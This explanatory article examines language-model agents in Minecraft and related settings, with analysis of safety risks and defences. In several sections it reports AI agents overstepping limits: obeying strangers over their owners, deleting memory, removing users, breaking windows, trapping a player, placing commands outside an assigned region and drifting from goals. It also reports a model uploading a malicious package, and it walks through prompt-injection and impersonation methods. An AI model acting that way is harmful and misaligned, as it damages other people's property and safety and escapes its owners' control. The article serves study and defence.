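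- **Cooking** meant gathering ingredients and making a meal. In a variant called Hell's Kitchen, an agent might need a recipe that only its teammate had.
- **Crafting** meant making an item such as a bookshelf from materials split between the agents. Sometimes an agent couldn't see the recipe.
- **Construction** meant following a blueprint. The researchers divided the materials so that no agent could finish the building alone.

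For cooking and crafting, the score is the share of tasks completed. For construction, it is an average of how closely each building matched its blueprint.

| | Cooking | Crafting | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 64% | 47% | 36% |
| **GPT-4o** | 40% | 17% | 31% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 36% | 16% | 19% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| **Llama 3 8B, with extra training** | 18% | 28% | 20% |

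Even the best models struggled to place more than 40% of a building's blocks correctly. Agents often undid earlier work. In one case, an agent laid a layer of stone and the others destroyed it. They shared a blueprint and a goal, so this wasn't sabotage. On a shared server, a bot would have even less information about why a neighbour had put a wall somewhere.

Success on cooking and crafting tasks fell from as much as 90% to less than 30% as the number of agents rose from two to five. The agents duplicated work, got in each other's way and lost track of who had what. In one attempt to make a golden carrot, Andy gave Jill some gold nuggets and Jill gave three back so that both would have some, although they needed the gold in one inventory.

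The researchers consider communication the agents' main weakness, citing the drop of up to 15% when agents had to explain detailed plans. In one of several examples that support this, Andy had the plan for a campfire and Jill had the coal. Andy never asked for it, so Jill went to make charcoal they didn't need.

The numbers are less convincing, because the samples in the appendix are small. Claude completed 12 of 14 crafting tasks with the full plan available and 8 of 11 with only part of it. Llama 3.3 70B did about equally well either way, completing 5 of 14 and 4 of 11. In the cooking tests, GPT-4o did best when both agents lacked recipes, completing 5 of 6 tasks. Hiding part of the plan probably did hurt performance, especially Claude's, but the tests don't reliably measure how much.

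The researchers also found that removing either the memory summary or the worked examples from the prompt cut Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on crafting tasks from 36% to 12%. Mindcraft's memory is therefore useful, even if it can't hold much.

The last row of the table shows the small Llama model after it was trained on the larger one's successful runs. Before this training it completed no crafting tasks, and afterward it scored higher than the larger model. Training a small model this way could make a capable bot cheaper to run.

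### Why the developers warn against public servers

The installation guide for Mindcraft starts with a warning: "Do not connect this bot to public servers with coding enabled." Code writing is off by default, and the `allow_insecure_coding` setting turns it on.

A stranger who joins the server could influence the code that the bot runs on its owner's computer. The model may do what the stranger asks in chat, since its prompt encourages it to accept requests. If the request leads to `!newAction`, the conversation is included in the prompt for writing code, so the stranger's words can affect the program that the model writes and the owner's computer runs. The stranger needs only an account that can join the server, and this could happen while the owner is asleep.

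Security researchers call the general problem prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in an outsider's text that it should have treated as data. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that files, web pages and user input can influence an agent's behaviour. In Minecraft, the text could also be on a sign, if the harness passes signs to the model.

A Mindcraft bot receives its legitimate orders through chat, so a stranger's message saying "give me your diamonds" looks much like a request from the owner. The stranger may not need to disguise the instruction as anything else.

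A stranger's message could cause harm at three levels:

- **The bot's conduct.** The bot might abandon its job, follow the stranger around, insult people or give away its belongings. The owner also pays for the model calls. This is annoying, but the owner can usually disconnect the bot and start again.
- **The shared world.** The bot might empty a chest, kill someone's animals or dig through a house. The owner may get the blame, because the bot uses the owner's account.
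- **The owner's computer.** A harmful program might read private files, steal passwords or use the computer to attack others. This could cost the owner much more than anything in the game.

The warning is about the third level. Turning off code writing greatly reduces that risk, but the bot can still take orders from strangers and damage the world with the ordinary commands.

### What each defence leaves open

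**Fixed commands** protect the owner's computer well because the model can only choose from functions that people have written and can check, though a bug in one of them could still cause trouble. They protect other players much less. For example, the fixed command `!takeFromChest` works on every chest. A developer can shorten the list of commands, and Mindcraft's task files have a field for blocked actions. A wood-gathering bot doesn't need `!attackPlayer`, but it can't do its job without `!collectBlocks`.

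The harness can keep **a list of trusted speakers** and discard everyone else's messages before the model reads them. This blocks most direct attacks from strangers. If the harness instead passes on every message and tells the model whom to trust, a persuasive stranger may still get through. The list also works only if strangers can't impersonate trusted players. On a server that checks accounts with Microsoft, a stranger can't log in under the owner's name, but some servers turn this check off.

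Even if the bot only obeys a list of trusted speakers, one of them can ask it to tear down a neighbour's wall. The list can also make accidents worse, because the bot will ignore anyone who isn't on it, including a player asking it to stop damaging their house.

A sandbox restricts what a program can use while it runs. Mindcraft has one for model-written code, and it is more dependable than an instruction in the prompt. The coding prompt that Hacks with Robots used includes an instruction not to import other libraries, but a model can still import them unless a working sandbox prevents it. Mindcraft's developers caution that their sandbox is still vulnerable to injection attacks. The sandbox also has to let the program control the bot, so it doesn't stop the program from digging up a garden.

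A container runs all of Mindcraft in an environment separated from most of the owner's files. The developers strongly recommend using one when enabling code writing and connecting to a remote server, though they don't promise complete safety. Their suggested command for starting the container with Docker, a popular container program, makes the file of API keys available inside it. Mindcraft needs a key to use a paid model, but a program that escaped the sandbox could probably read the file, and anyone who stole the keys could run up charges on the owner's account.

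Containers also share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. Cortex's *sandboxing agents part 1*, a post on the software company's engineering blog, argues that this makes them unsuitable for running code a language model has just written, because a flaw in the kernel could let the code escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates the code better.

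The programmer Willison (2026) shared advice to restrict coding agents' network access and keep credentials out of their reach. A Mindcraft bot needs to contact only the Minecraft server and its model provider, so an owner could block nearly everything else. Giving the bot a separate API key with a low spending limit would reduce the cost if someone stole the key.

Sandboxes and containers can't protect the shared world, because breaking a block is a normal action for the bot. The server has to restrict which blocks the bot's account may break.

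### Other connectors

Several other projects connect a language model to a Minecraft bot, and they differ in who can give orders and what the model can do.

*Minecraft MCP Bot* gives an AI assistant access to all of Mineflayer's functions through one general tool. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software. The developer rates the current risk as high and warns that the project has no command filtering or sandbox, adding, "It could set your world on fire." The bot is supposed to run only in trusted places such as a private server. Planned improvements include approved commands, limits on how much the bot can do, and a log of every command.

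*ClaudeMCP* works only in single-player worlds and worlds shared over a local network, so the people affected are likely to know each other. The owner gives orders in Claude's desktop app instead of the game's chat, and can use chat commands to set permissions for friends. This separation makes it easier for a harness to treat other players' words as information rather than instructions, though the model might still follow instructions it reads in the game.

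The Minecraft bot company Elefant lets more people talk to a bot. Its *FAQ* recommends private whispers, but says players can also talk to other people's bots by using the bots' names in chat while standing nearby. This is friendlier, and it is how people expect to talk to another player. It also means that a stranger nearby may be able to influence a bot, unless the company has limited what strangers can request.

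Bingham (2024, *Claude plays Minecraft*) demonstrated a bot called Rocky at a conference. Much like Mindcraft, Rocky turns chat requests into calls to a set of tools. The design is popular because players already know how to use chat and don't have to leave the game to ask for help.

### Whose orders should a bot follow?

The best evidence on agents that several people can talk to comes from outside Minecraft. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with email accounts, a command line and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents used Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, and twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

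The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look obviously harmful. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number but sent the full email that contained it when asked for the email instead.

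Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. When that researcher took the owner's display name in an existing channel, the agent noticed because the researcher's account ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. There it accepted the name and deleted its memory files when told to. A Minecraft bot should use ordinary code to check the sender's account whenever it receives an order.

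Another attack lasted longer because it used the agent's memory. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a constitution for the chat server and save a link to it. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with instructions for each one. Ash followed the new rules, tried to get other agents to shut down, and shared the document with another agent without being asked. It also removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members.

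A Minecraft bot that saved the location of a town's rules could have the same problem if anyone could rewrite them. Mindcraft's short memory could also keep a stranger's false claim without recording who made it.

The agents did resist some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of fake system messages and similar tricks, and several attempts to get help with forging an email also failed. They seem to have been better at spotting obvious attacks than at checking whether an ordinary request came from someone entitled to make it. Ordinary requests may matter more for a bot on a Minecraft server, where a player could ask it to clear trees that someone else planted as a garden.

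Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't measure how often agents fail, so an owner can't use their results to estimate how likely any of this is. Their agents could also do far more than a Mindcraft bot with code writing turned off, and newer models may be harder to fool.

The researchers argue, however, that one cause is structural, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. They found that agents tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". A harness can help by checking accounts and filtering messages, but once it has mixed everyone's messages into one conversation, it is hard to determine whose words led the model to choose a command.

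A sensible order of authority for a Minecraft bot would put the server's rules first, because the bot is a guest there. Its owner would come next, then friends with permission to ask for particular things. Strangers shouldn't be able to give it new jobs, but they should be able to stop it from damaging their property.

The harness could handle this by letting anyone on the server trigger `!stop` without going through the model. Some players would abuse it. In one *Agents of Chaos* test, a researcher used guilt to make Ash agree to leave its own chat server, and it stayed only after its owner stepped in. But stopping a Minecraft bot unnecessarily mostly wastes its owner's time, which is less harmful than letting it ignore a neighbour and destroy something that took months to build.

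A stranger might also lie about owning a house. The bot can safely leave the house alone without knowing whether the claim is true, but it would need better evidence before handing over what is in the chests.

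## Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a shared server: broken windows and unwanted protection (2024)

In October 2024, the X user repligate described a Minecraft server whose players had used Mindcraft to add two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Sonnet was good at collecting gold and keeping the players safe from monsters. It also left holes in the landscape, broke the windows of the players' house and tried to wall in someone it was guarding.

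The account is a single post on X by repligate, who calls Sonnet's behaviour "the closest thing I've seen to Bostrom-style catastrophic AI misalignment". The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a powerful AI could do enormous damage while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless. Andrzejewski, who tested his own Minecraft agent, links to the post, and a forum user named Micael copied its text into *AI trying to play Minecraft*.

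### Gold, holes and glass

When the players told Sonnet they needed some gold, it would answer something like "Understood, now focusing on objective to maximize gold acquisition". It wrote self-critical notes in a diary and changed its approach when something didn't work. The players hardly ever saw it collecting, but they found the holes it had dug, and repligate often fell into them.

Sonnet sometimes brought things back to a chest in the players' house. According to repligate, it smashed the windows every time it went in or out, and never used the door or dug through a wall. The players could tell from the broken glass that it had visited.

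Opus caused no such trouble, but this doesn't show that it was more careful. It often forgot to do anything in the game because it was busy role-playing in chat, and while it was only chatting it had no reason to go through a window. A fair comparison of the two models would require getting Opus to carry gold into the house.

### Why the windows and not the door?

The pathfinder is the most likely cause of the broken windows, since its default settings let it dig but not open doors. Its route scoring also favors blocks that break quickly. Breaking a block adds a penalty of 1 to a route, plus 3 for each second of digging, while a step forward adds 1.

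| Block | Time to break by hand | Cost of breaking one |
|---|---|---|
| **Glass** | 0.45 seconds | 2.35 |
| **Oak planks** | 3 seconds | 10 |
| **Oak door** | 4.5 seconds | 14.5 |

A character is two blocks tall, so it needs a gap two blocks high. Going through a window has a penalty of 4.7, compared with 20 for a plank wall. For a bot with empty hands, the window has a much lower penalty than the wall or the closed door.

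Better tools narrow the difference because they break cobblestone faster, while glass breaks at the same speed with any tool, according to the wiki page *Glass*. A bot needs at least an iron pickaxe to mine gold ore, and that pickaxe breaks cobblestone in half a second, for a cost of 2.5, which is still slightly higher than the cost of glass. With a diamond pickaxe, the cost of cobblestone falls to 2.2, so the bot should start breaking through walls instead of windows.

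The pathfinder explains the whole pattern repligate noticed, including the intact walls. Repligate made a similar suggestion in passing: "Perhaps this was the least-action path."

A bot could reuse the gap left by a broken window on its next trip, so the repeated breakage needs explaining. The players may have kept replacing the glass, or the house may have had windows on several sides. If returning to the first gap meant more than about five extra steps, breaking a second window would be easier.

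Later versions of Mindcraft first look for a route that leaves glass and glass panes intact, and they try to open doors along the way. If they find no such route, they fall back on the destructive settings. Mindcraft's developers probably added this rule because they had seen bots break windows. But these changes came after repligate's post, and without the bot's logs we can't be sure how it moved in 2024. For part of the time, Sonnet could also write its own code, so it may not always have used Mindcraft's movement functions.

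### What Sonnet may not have known

The players don't seem to have told Sonnet to use the door or leave the windows alone. They also asked for gold without limiting the amount or saying where to dig. A person wouldn't normally need to be told not to break windows, but a person would see the glass break.

Sonnet may not have known that it was breaking anything. Unless it asked Mindcraft for more information, it could order the bot to go to the chest and learn only that the bot had arrived. *Collaborating Action by Action* mentions initial tests in which adding images didn't change performance much, but those tests measured how well the agents did their tasks. An image might still help Sonnet notice a broken window.

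This weakens repligate's explanation that Sonnet was "innocently and single-mindedly committed" to its objectives. The broken windows would be evidence of single-mindedness only if Sonnet knew about the damage and carried on anyway.

Sonnet's description of its task is better evidence of single-mindedness. The players wanted some gold, but Sonnet set out to maximize it, a choice the pathfinder has no influence over. A model that replaces "some" with "as much as possible" has no point at which to stop digging, so it digs more holes.

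Mindcraft's instructions may have encouraged this. The prompt for the 2025 experiments calls the model "a task-focused Minecraft bot", and the one for writing code tells it to "be maximally efficient and task-focused". The players in 2024 may have used different wording. Opus was on the same server and apparently didn't become absorbed in collecting gold, so the choice of model probably mattered too.

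### How to tell the explanations apart

An experimenter could first test the bot without the language model. A short script would send it to the chest and back ten times, using the same version of Mindcraft's movement code, the same house and the same tools. If the windows broke, the pathfinder would be enough to explain the damage. If the bot got in without breaking anything, Sonnet must have done more than send it to the chest.

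Next, the experimenter would put Sonnet back and give it a working command for opening doors. After each trip, the harness would report any broken glass. In half of the trials, the players would also ask Sonnet to leave the windows alone.

If Sonnet switched to the door as soon as it had information about the damage, the problem was that it had lacked that information. If it switched only when the players asked, their earlier instructions had not been clear enough. It would be worrying if the bot had information about the broken glass, a working door and a clear request to use it, but still went through the window because that was faster.

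To investigate the holes, the experimenter could compare how the bot responds to "we need some gold" and "bring us 20 gold ingots and fill in any holes". If it brought 20 ingots and filled in the holes when given the second request, that would suggest the original request was too vague. If it kept mining after the twentieth ingot, that would be better evidence of a fixation on gold.

### Protection that looked like an attack

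Later, the players asked Sonnet to protect them. It teleported from one player to another every few seconds, looked for threats near each of them and killed any it found. Ordinary accounts can't teleport, so the bot probably had access to operator commands. repligate found the protection disconcerting but very effective, because Sonnet killed monsters within seconds.

Then someone told Sonnet to protect repligate in particular. Sonnet wrote a program that, as before, teleported to repligate and checked for threats, but this one also placed a barrier of blocks around repligate. At first, repligate thought it was an attack and tried to run away. The program adjusted to repligate's new position and kept building.

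The barrier was part of the model's plan, not a side effect of pathfinding. Sonnet's program placed blocks around a person, whereas the pathfinder places them to help the bot climb or cross gaps.

The plan made some sense as a way to keep monsters out. Many Minecraft players seal themselves into a small shelter at night, where zombies can't hit them through the walls. But people who ask for protection usually still want to move around, and Sonnet didn't allow for this when it followed the instruction to protect repligate.

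The most troubling part is that when repligate ran, Sonnet's program seems to have used the movement only to work out where the next blocks should go. A human bodyguard would probably realise that something was wrong if the person they were protecting ran away. The model may not even have received any sign that repligate was running, because a program can follow a player's coordinates without sending them back to the model.

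A safer program could have stopped building when the player left the barrier, then asked in chat whether the player wanted a shelter. It could also have left a gap for a door. These changes are easy to make once someone has thought of them, but the next request might cause a different problem. For example, a bot guarding a farmer's sheep might kill a neighbour's pet wolf because wolves hunt sheep.

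repligate was also unsettled by the way Sonnet responded to the output of its code, with remarks such as "Thanks for the stats". repligate took this as a sign that it didn't distinguish between living and non-living parts of its environment. That's a lot to conclude from a polite reply. Mindcraft puts the results of commands into the same conversation as the players' messages, and chat models tend to reply to whatever comes last.

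### How much weight the account can bear

There is no obvious reason to doubt that the windows were broken, since broken windows are easy to notice and repligate says the whole group saw them. The details are less certain, because repligate didn't publish logs or count the trips or broken panes, and gave Sonnet's words from memory or in paraphrase. The exact wording matters because the case for single-mindedness relies heavily on the word "maximize".

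The model is also old. The post dates from 18 October 2024, four days before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion* describes how the X user Adonis Singh soon used the upgrade in Mindcraft to build a large house with domes. The newer version could therefore do an ambitious job in the same software, but Singh was testing its building, not trying to repeat what repligate had seen.

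The MineCollab tests came closer to the shared-server case, because agents in them undid one another's building work. They did this more often when a long task gave them more to remember, so some damage by bots may come from forgetting what a wall is for rather than from fixating on a goal. But these agents were working on unfinished buildings in test worlds where no one lived.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the gold and bodyguard requests with a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may be better at guessing what people would mind, and newer versions of Mindcraft treat glass differently, so a bot today might leave the windows alone for either reason.

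Stronger models still show some of the tendency that worried repligate. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving newer Claude models, it found recklessness, which it defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". In one case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Claude also tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model in Minecraft could make a similar mistake by treating the server as a game in which nothing matters, even though the people who built the houses may care about them a lot.

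These incidents make repligate's interpretation more plausible in general. They don't tell us why the bot broke the windows.

### Measuring side effects

An experimenter could measure the damage by saving the world before the bot starts and comparing it with the world afterwards. A bot has to remove some blocks to collect logs or gold, so it's fairer to compare its changes with the minimum the task requires than to count every changed block.

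Suppose a player wants ten oak logs. In one copy of the world, a careful person takes all ten from two trees. In another, the bot takes seven from trees and three from a house, breaks four glass panes and leaves two blocks of dirt behind.

| Change | Minimal solution | Bot's run | Extra changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logs taken from trees** | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| **Logs taken from a house** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
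| **Glass panes broken** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Dirt blocks left behind** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 10 | 16 | 9 |

Subtracting one total from the other gives only six side effects, because the three logs the bot took from the house offset the three fewer it took from the trees. Comparing each kind of change separately gives nine.

The nine changes aren't equally bad. Anyone can remove two blocks of dirt in a few seconds, but broken glass drops nothing unless the tool has an enchantment called Silk Touch. The owner normally has to make more glass from sand. If the residents gave each house log a weight of 2, each pane 3 and each block of dirt 1, the score would be:

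```
(3 × 2) + (4 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 20
```

The same method works for the holes that repligate fell into. Suppose that, to get the same amount of gold, a careful miner digs out 150 blocks and leaves one opening at the surface, while the bot digs out 400 and leaves nine. The bot has made 250 extra changes, but the eight extra openings probably matter more to people walking above.

A Minecraft world also changes by itself, as wheat grows and creepers blow things up. A third copy of the world with no bot in it shows roughly how much would have changed anyway. Several runs are better than one, because a creeper might explode in only one of the copies.

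*SafeLife* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) used a similar comparison. Its levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die according to simple rules. The software runs each level forward with and without the agent's changes, then measures how much the two resulting distributions of cells differ. Agents trained for reward did well at their tasks but tended to cause large side effects. A test therefore needs separate scores for completing the task and for avoiding damage, because a bot scored only on side effects could get the top score by doing nothing.

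In the MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022, human judges watched videos of two agents and chose the better performance. Two of the four Minecraft tasks were to build an animal pen and a house in a village, and the instructions for both told agents not to harm the village. Judges could take damage into account, but they were comparing overall performance, so an agent that knocked down a neighbour's wall might still beat one that damaged nothing but built a worse house.

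MineCollab's blueprint software could help detect damage to buildings, because one of its commands lists the blocks that still need fixing. An experimenter could turn a neighbour's house into a blueprint before the bot starts, then run the command afterwards to list each missing pane with its coordinates. The bot could also use the list to repair the house, although it would need to find glass first.

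Comparing the blocks in saved copies of the world would miss much of what went wrong with Sonnet's protection. Nine blocks of dirt can enclose a standing player, with two on each of the four sides and one on top. A simple count wouldn't distinguish them from nine blocks that a bot forgot to remove after climbing a tree. If the bot removes them before the experimenter saves the world, the comparison won't show them at all.

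To catch this, the experimenter would need to record what happens to the players as well as the blocks, including how long anyone was trapped and whether they tried to leave. The experimenter could also record dead animals and items missing from chests. Asking the players afterwards whether they wanted the bot back would also help.

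## The diamond maximizer: an agent with operator commands and a boundary

Michael Andrzejewski told his agent to fill one exactly defined region of a Minecraft world with diamond blocks and leave everything outside it alone. The players who asked Sonnet for gold hadn't told it where it could dig. Andrzejewski began the project at a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and his hackathon partner, Melwina Albuquerque, polished the paper they submitted.

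Andrzejewski reports in *Detecting AI agent failure modes in simulations* that the agent failed in all of its first five attempts. Some of its commands reached outside the region, some crashed the game, and later it stopped pursuing diamonds and started building a castle. After he changed the prompt and added a second model to check the first, the agent succeeded in five out of five attempts.

### A loop with a short memory

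The agent acted through operator commands, so it didn't have to dig, carry or craft anything. Its harness repeated four steps:

1. It sent the model the objective, the model's ten most recent actions and the word "Continue".
2. The model replied with one or more commands.
3. The game ran them.
4. The harness added the reply to the list of actions and dropped the oldest one if there were more than ten.

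The short list kept the text within the model's input limit. The objective stayed at the top throughout, but the oldest actions dropped off the list. When the model chose action 14, it could see only actions 4 to 13. Andrzejewski suggests screenshots as a future improvement, so the model probably had to work out from its recent commands which parts of the region were already full.

The prompt calls the model "an all-powerful god named 'Diamond Maximizer'" and encourages it to use its power creatively. The prompt also gives the coordinates of the region and instructs the model to maximize the number of diamonds inside that region.

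### The arithmetic of /fill

The `/fill` command takes two opposite corners and a type of block. This one would cover the lowest three layers of the region:

```
/fill -50 -64 -50 50 -62 50 minecraft:diamond_block
```

Both corners count. In a bug report on the game's official tracker, Mojang's *32768 is specified as the maximum allowed area size*, a fill from −15 to 16 along each axis comes to 32 blocks each way, or 32,768 in all. Andrzejewski describes his region as 100 by 100 by 320, but the coordinates in his prompt run from −50 to 50 in both horizontal directions and from −64 to 256 in height, which makes it slightly larger:

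```
whole region:  101 × 101 × 321 = 3,274,521 blocks
one layer:     101 × 101       =    10,201 blocks
three layers:  10,201 × 3      =    30,603 blocks
commands:      321 ÷ 3         =       107
```

A single `/fill` can change at most 32,768 blocks, enough for at most three layers of the region. The prompt gives a cube 32 blocks wide as an example of the largest permitted size, but cubes that size don't fit the region evenly, and an agent that used them would need 4 × 4 × 11 = 176 commands. A player placing one block every second by hand, without stopping to sleep, would need 38 days.

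These are commands, and one action can include several. A model that wrote eight commands in each reply could finish in 14 actions, while one that wrote a single command per reply would have covered about an eighth of the region by then. An action's number therefore doesn't show how much of the work was done by that point.

### Commands that reached too far

At first the agent used many commands besides `/fill`. It placed single blocks with `/setblock`, copied finished areas with `/clone`, and created diamond items with `/give` and `/summon`. It also created chests of diamonds and made diamonds appear on entities (players, animals, monsters, dropped items and other things that aren't blocks). Some of these commands affected places outside the region, and some crashed the game.

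Part of the trouble came from selectors, which are short codes that stand for a group of targets. According to the wiki page *Target selectors*, `@e` stands for every living entity in the loaded parts of the world, plus every living player online. An invented example shows what this can do:

```
/execute at @e run setblock ~ ~ ~ minecraft:diamond_block
```

The three tildes mean "at this position", so the game puts a diamond block where each entity is standing. If Anna is in her kitchen half a kilometre from the region, the game also puts a block where she is standing.

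The boundary was only a set of numbers in the prompt and was never set as a limit in the game. The game selects the targets of `@e` from its own list of entities, which doesn't include the boundary. Someone who checks the command for coordinates outside the region won't find any, because the command contains no coordinates.

A selector can include a boundary, but the model has to write it in:

```
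@e[x=-50,y=-64,z=-50,dx=100,dy=320,dz=100]
```

The first three values set a corner of the box, and the other three set its size. The last three are easy to leave out by mistake. Without them, the position only restricts the search to one dimension in Minecraft's Java Edition, such as the ordinary world or the Nether, so `@e[x=0,y=0,z=0]` selects every loaded entity in that dimension. With all six values, the search still includes a cow standing across the border, because an entity only has to touch the box to be selected.

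Andrzejewski doesn't identify the command that crashed the game. It may have created too many entities. For example, a command that summoned a new creature at every existing entity would double the total each time it ran, so 100 entities would become more than 100,000 after ten runs.

### From diamond blocks to a castle

Andrzejewski then revised the prompt to steer the agent towards `/fill`, and the crashes stopped. For the first five to ten actions the agent placed only diamond blocks. At about action 14 it placed diamond ore, as it did at roughly the same point in several trials. At action 22 it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions it moved on to building what looked like a castle from gold, glass and end stone, a pale rock from the dragon's dimension.

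This is goal drift, which Andrzejewski contrasts with goal misgeneralisation, an older problem in which a network learns the wrong goal during training. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a Minecraft example of misgeneralisation in VPT, the network that OpenAI trained on videos. VPT mistook a villager in brown clothes, standing under leaves, for a tree trunk and punched the villager to death. A network with that fault can make the mistake on its first action, whereas the diamond agent started correctly and got worse.

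The diamond ore is a doubtful case, though. The goal in the prompt is "diamonds", not specifically diamond blocks, and ore does contain diamonds. It's a poor choice, since a block of ore normally yields one diamond and a diamond block is made from nine, but a model told to be creative might have considered it part of the job. The same defense doesn't work for the gold ore, which contains no diamonds.

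Andrzejewski's explanation is that the model occasionally picks an unlikely word, such as `diamond_ore` where `diamond_block` was far more probable, and that the slip then stays in the list of recent actions and makes another slip more likely. The timing fits the second part, since ore placed at action 14 would stay in the list until action 24 and so would still have been there when the model chose gold.

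The first half fits less well, because the timing of rare accidents would vary widely. If the model had a one in 14 chance of slipping at each action, about three runs in ten would go wrong within the first five actions, and one in ten would get past 30. Drift that begins near action 14 in trial after trial suggests a more regular cause. The window is an obvious candidate, since the model had just begun to lose its earliest actions. Or the instruction to be creative may have led the model to try something new after ten near-identical commands in a row.

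Changing the length of the window would help settle this. If the drift began around action nine with a five-action window and around action 24 with a twenty-action window, the missing history would be the likely cause. An experimenter could also insert one ore command into the record of a run that was going well. If the model carried on with diamond blocks, a single stray word wouldn't be enough to explain the castle.

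### A second model with no history

To remedy this, Andrzejewski used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. From time to time, a copy of Haiku with no memory of earlier checks compared the agent's recent actions with its goal. If the agent had strayed, the harness prompted it with the goal again. Unlike the Observer that watched the dragon team, this checker could change what the agent did.

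Leaving out the memory makes sense because a checker with a record of the castle going up wall by wall might start to treat the castle as the plan. A fresh copy has only the goal and some commands that place glass, which don't match the goal.

Andrzejewski also needed a fast checker. Human players could talk to the agent while it worked, but it ran commands so quickly that by the time they noticed a problem, it was already doing something else.

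The improvement from no successes in five trials to five in five is unlikely to be luck. If the changes had made no difference, the chance of all five successes landing in the second group would be only 1 in 252. But the true success rate could still be well below 100%, since a system that succeeded just 55% of the time would manage five in a row about once in 20 tries.

It is harder to tell which change improved the results. Between the first set of trials and the last, Andrzejewski rewrote the prompt, steered the agent towards one command and added the checker. The revised prompt wasn't enough alone, because he saw the drift after revising it, but he gives no success rate for that stage. The checker both looked for deviations and prompted a reminder. A timer that repeated the goal every five actions, with no second model, might have worked just as well.

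Andrzejewski is also inconsistent about how well the checker worked. He writes in one place that it "completely eliminated the goal drift issues", but in his list of lessons that it "struggled to recognize subtle goal drift". He credits the revised prompt with preventing crashes, and later credits the safety system. Neither the agent nor the checker detected the problem with selectors at first.

He may be describing earlier and later versions of the checker. The two statements about drift could also both be true of the same version, because success was judged by the finished region. An agent that laid some ore, escaped notice and later covered it with diamond blocks would still count as a success. That hardly matters on an empty test map, but on a server with neighbours, damage along the way matters even if the final result is right.

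### A boundary in the prompt and a boundary in code

The prompt's list of command limitations includes both the 32,768-block maximum and the instruction to stay within the coordinates, but the game enforces only the maximum. A fill command that exceeds it fails, while one of the permitted size runs even if it targets somebody's garden outside the coordinates.

Minecraft's official changelog describes the setting `commandModificationBlockLimit` as the most blocks that one `/fill` or `/clone` may change. The default is 32,768, according to Minecraft Wiki's *Game rule*, and an operator can lower it. The setting can't replace a boundary because it doesn't limit where the changes happen, and an agent can get past it by sending more commands. A player complained in Mojang's *Setblock command does not obey commandModificationBlockLimit gamerule* that `/setblock` still worked with the limit at zero,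 and Mojang closed the report as invalid.

Andrzejewski's harness could have enforced the real boundary itself, since every command passed through it on the way to the game:

```
for each command in the model's reply:
    if it is a chat message, send it
    if it is anything else except /fill, reject it
    if either corner is not six plain numbers' worth of
        position inside the region, reject it
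    if the block is not diamond_block, reject it
    otherwise, run it
```

The third test compares each of the six numbers in the command with the limits for its axis. It should reject tildes and anything else it can't interpret. These few lines would have stopped the selectors, the stray fills, the ore, the gold and the castle, without relying on a model to check. Servers can also restrict selectors. On Paper, as PaperMC's *Entities and players* explains, an account needs a separate permission to use them, so an owner could withhold it from a bot.

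A check like this can block bad commands without leading the model to issue good ones. If the model had kept trying to build a castle, the harness might have rejected gold and glass for hours while the region stayed half empty. A second model could then help by restating the goal, and the neighbours wouldn't have to rely on it alone for protection.

Code also protects only what its author described. A river that runs through the region will dry up downstream once the diamonds block it. A player standing inside will be sealed in solid diamond and suffocate, and the rules allow this. A ban on touching anything outside the region is easy to program because six numbers define the region, but many limits that people care about, such as not spoiling anyone's view, can't be written that way.

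Enforcing the boundary also prevents researchers from learning whether the model would have stayed inside it on its own. Logging the rejected commands mostly solves this problem. A model that tries to cross the boundary 40 times in an hour needs attention even if it never succeeds.

### Measured studies of goal drift

The diamond experiment had one task, a handful of trials and no numerical measure of drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. A model managed the firm's shares with one assigned goal, such as keeping carbon emissions low. It then received news articles and emails with arguments for pursuing profit, but none contained an order to change course.

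The drift score runs from 0 to 1. A model that puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt only stated profit as the goal. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called profit the "one and only goal" and told the models to ignore emissions.

The models had more trouble changing direction. In this test, they pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the model family that broke the windows, barely drifted after 64. The models were also more likely to keep unsuitable shares they already owned than to buy new ones. A Minecraft agent with the same weakness might stop building the castle when reminded but leave the walls standing.

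Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with one long, meaningless message that kept the goal equally far back in the text. When they filled the history with nonsense replies, the drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own recent behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

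Copying would explain why the diamond agent kept going once it had placed gold, but not how the drift began. A model that copied its last ten actions at action 14 would have placed more diamond blocks. Also, nobody was pressing the diamond agent to prefer gold, so the two experiments may not be measuring the same thing.

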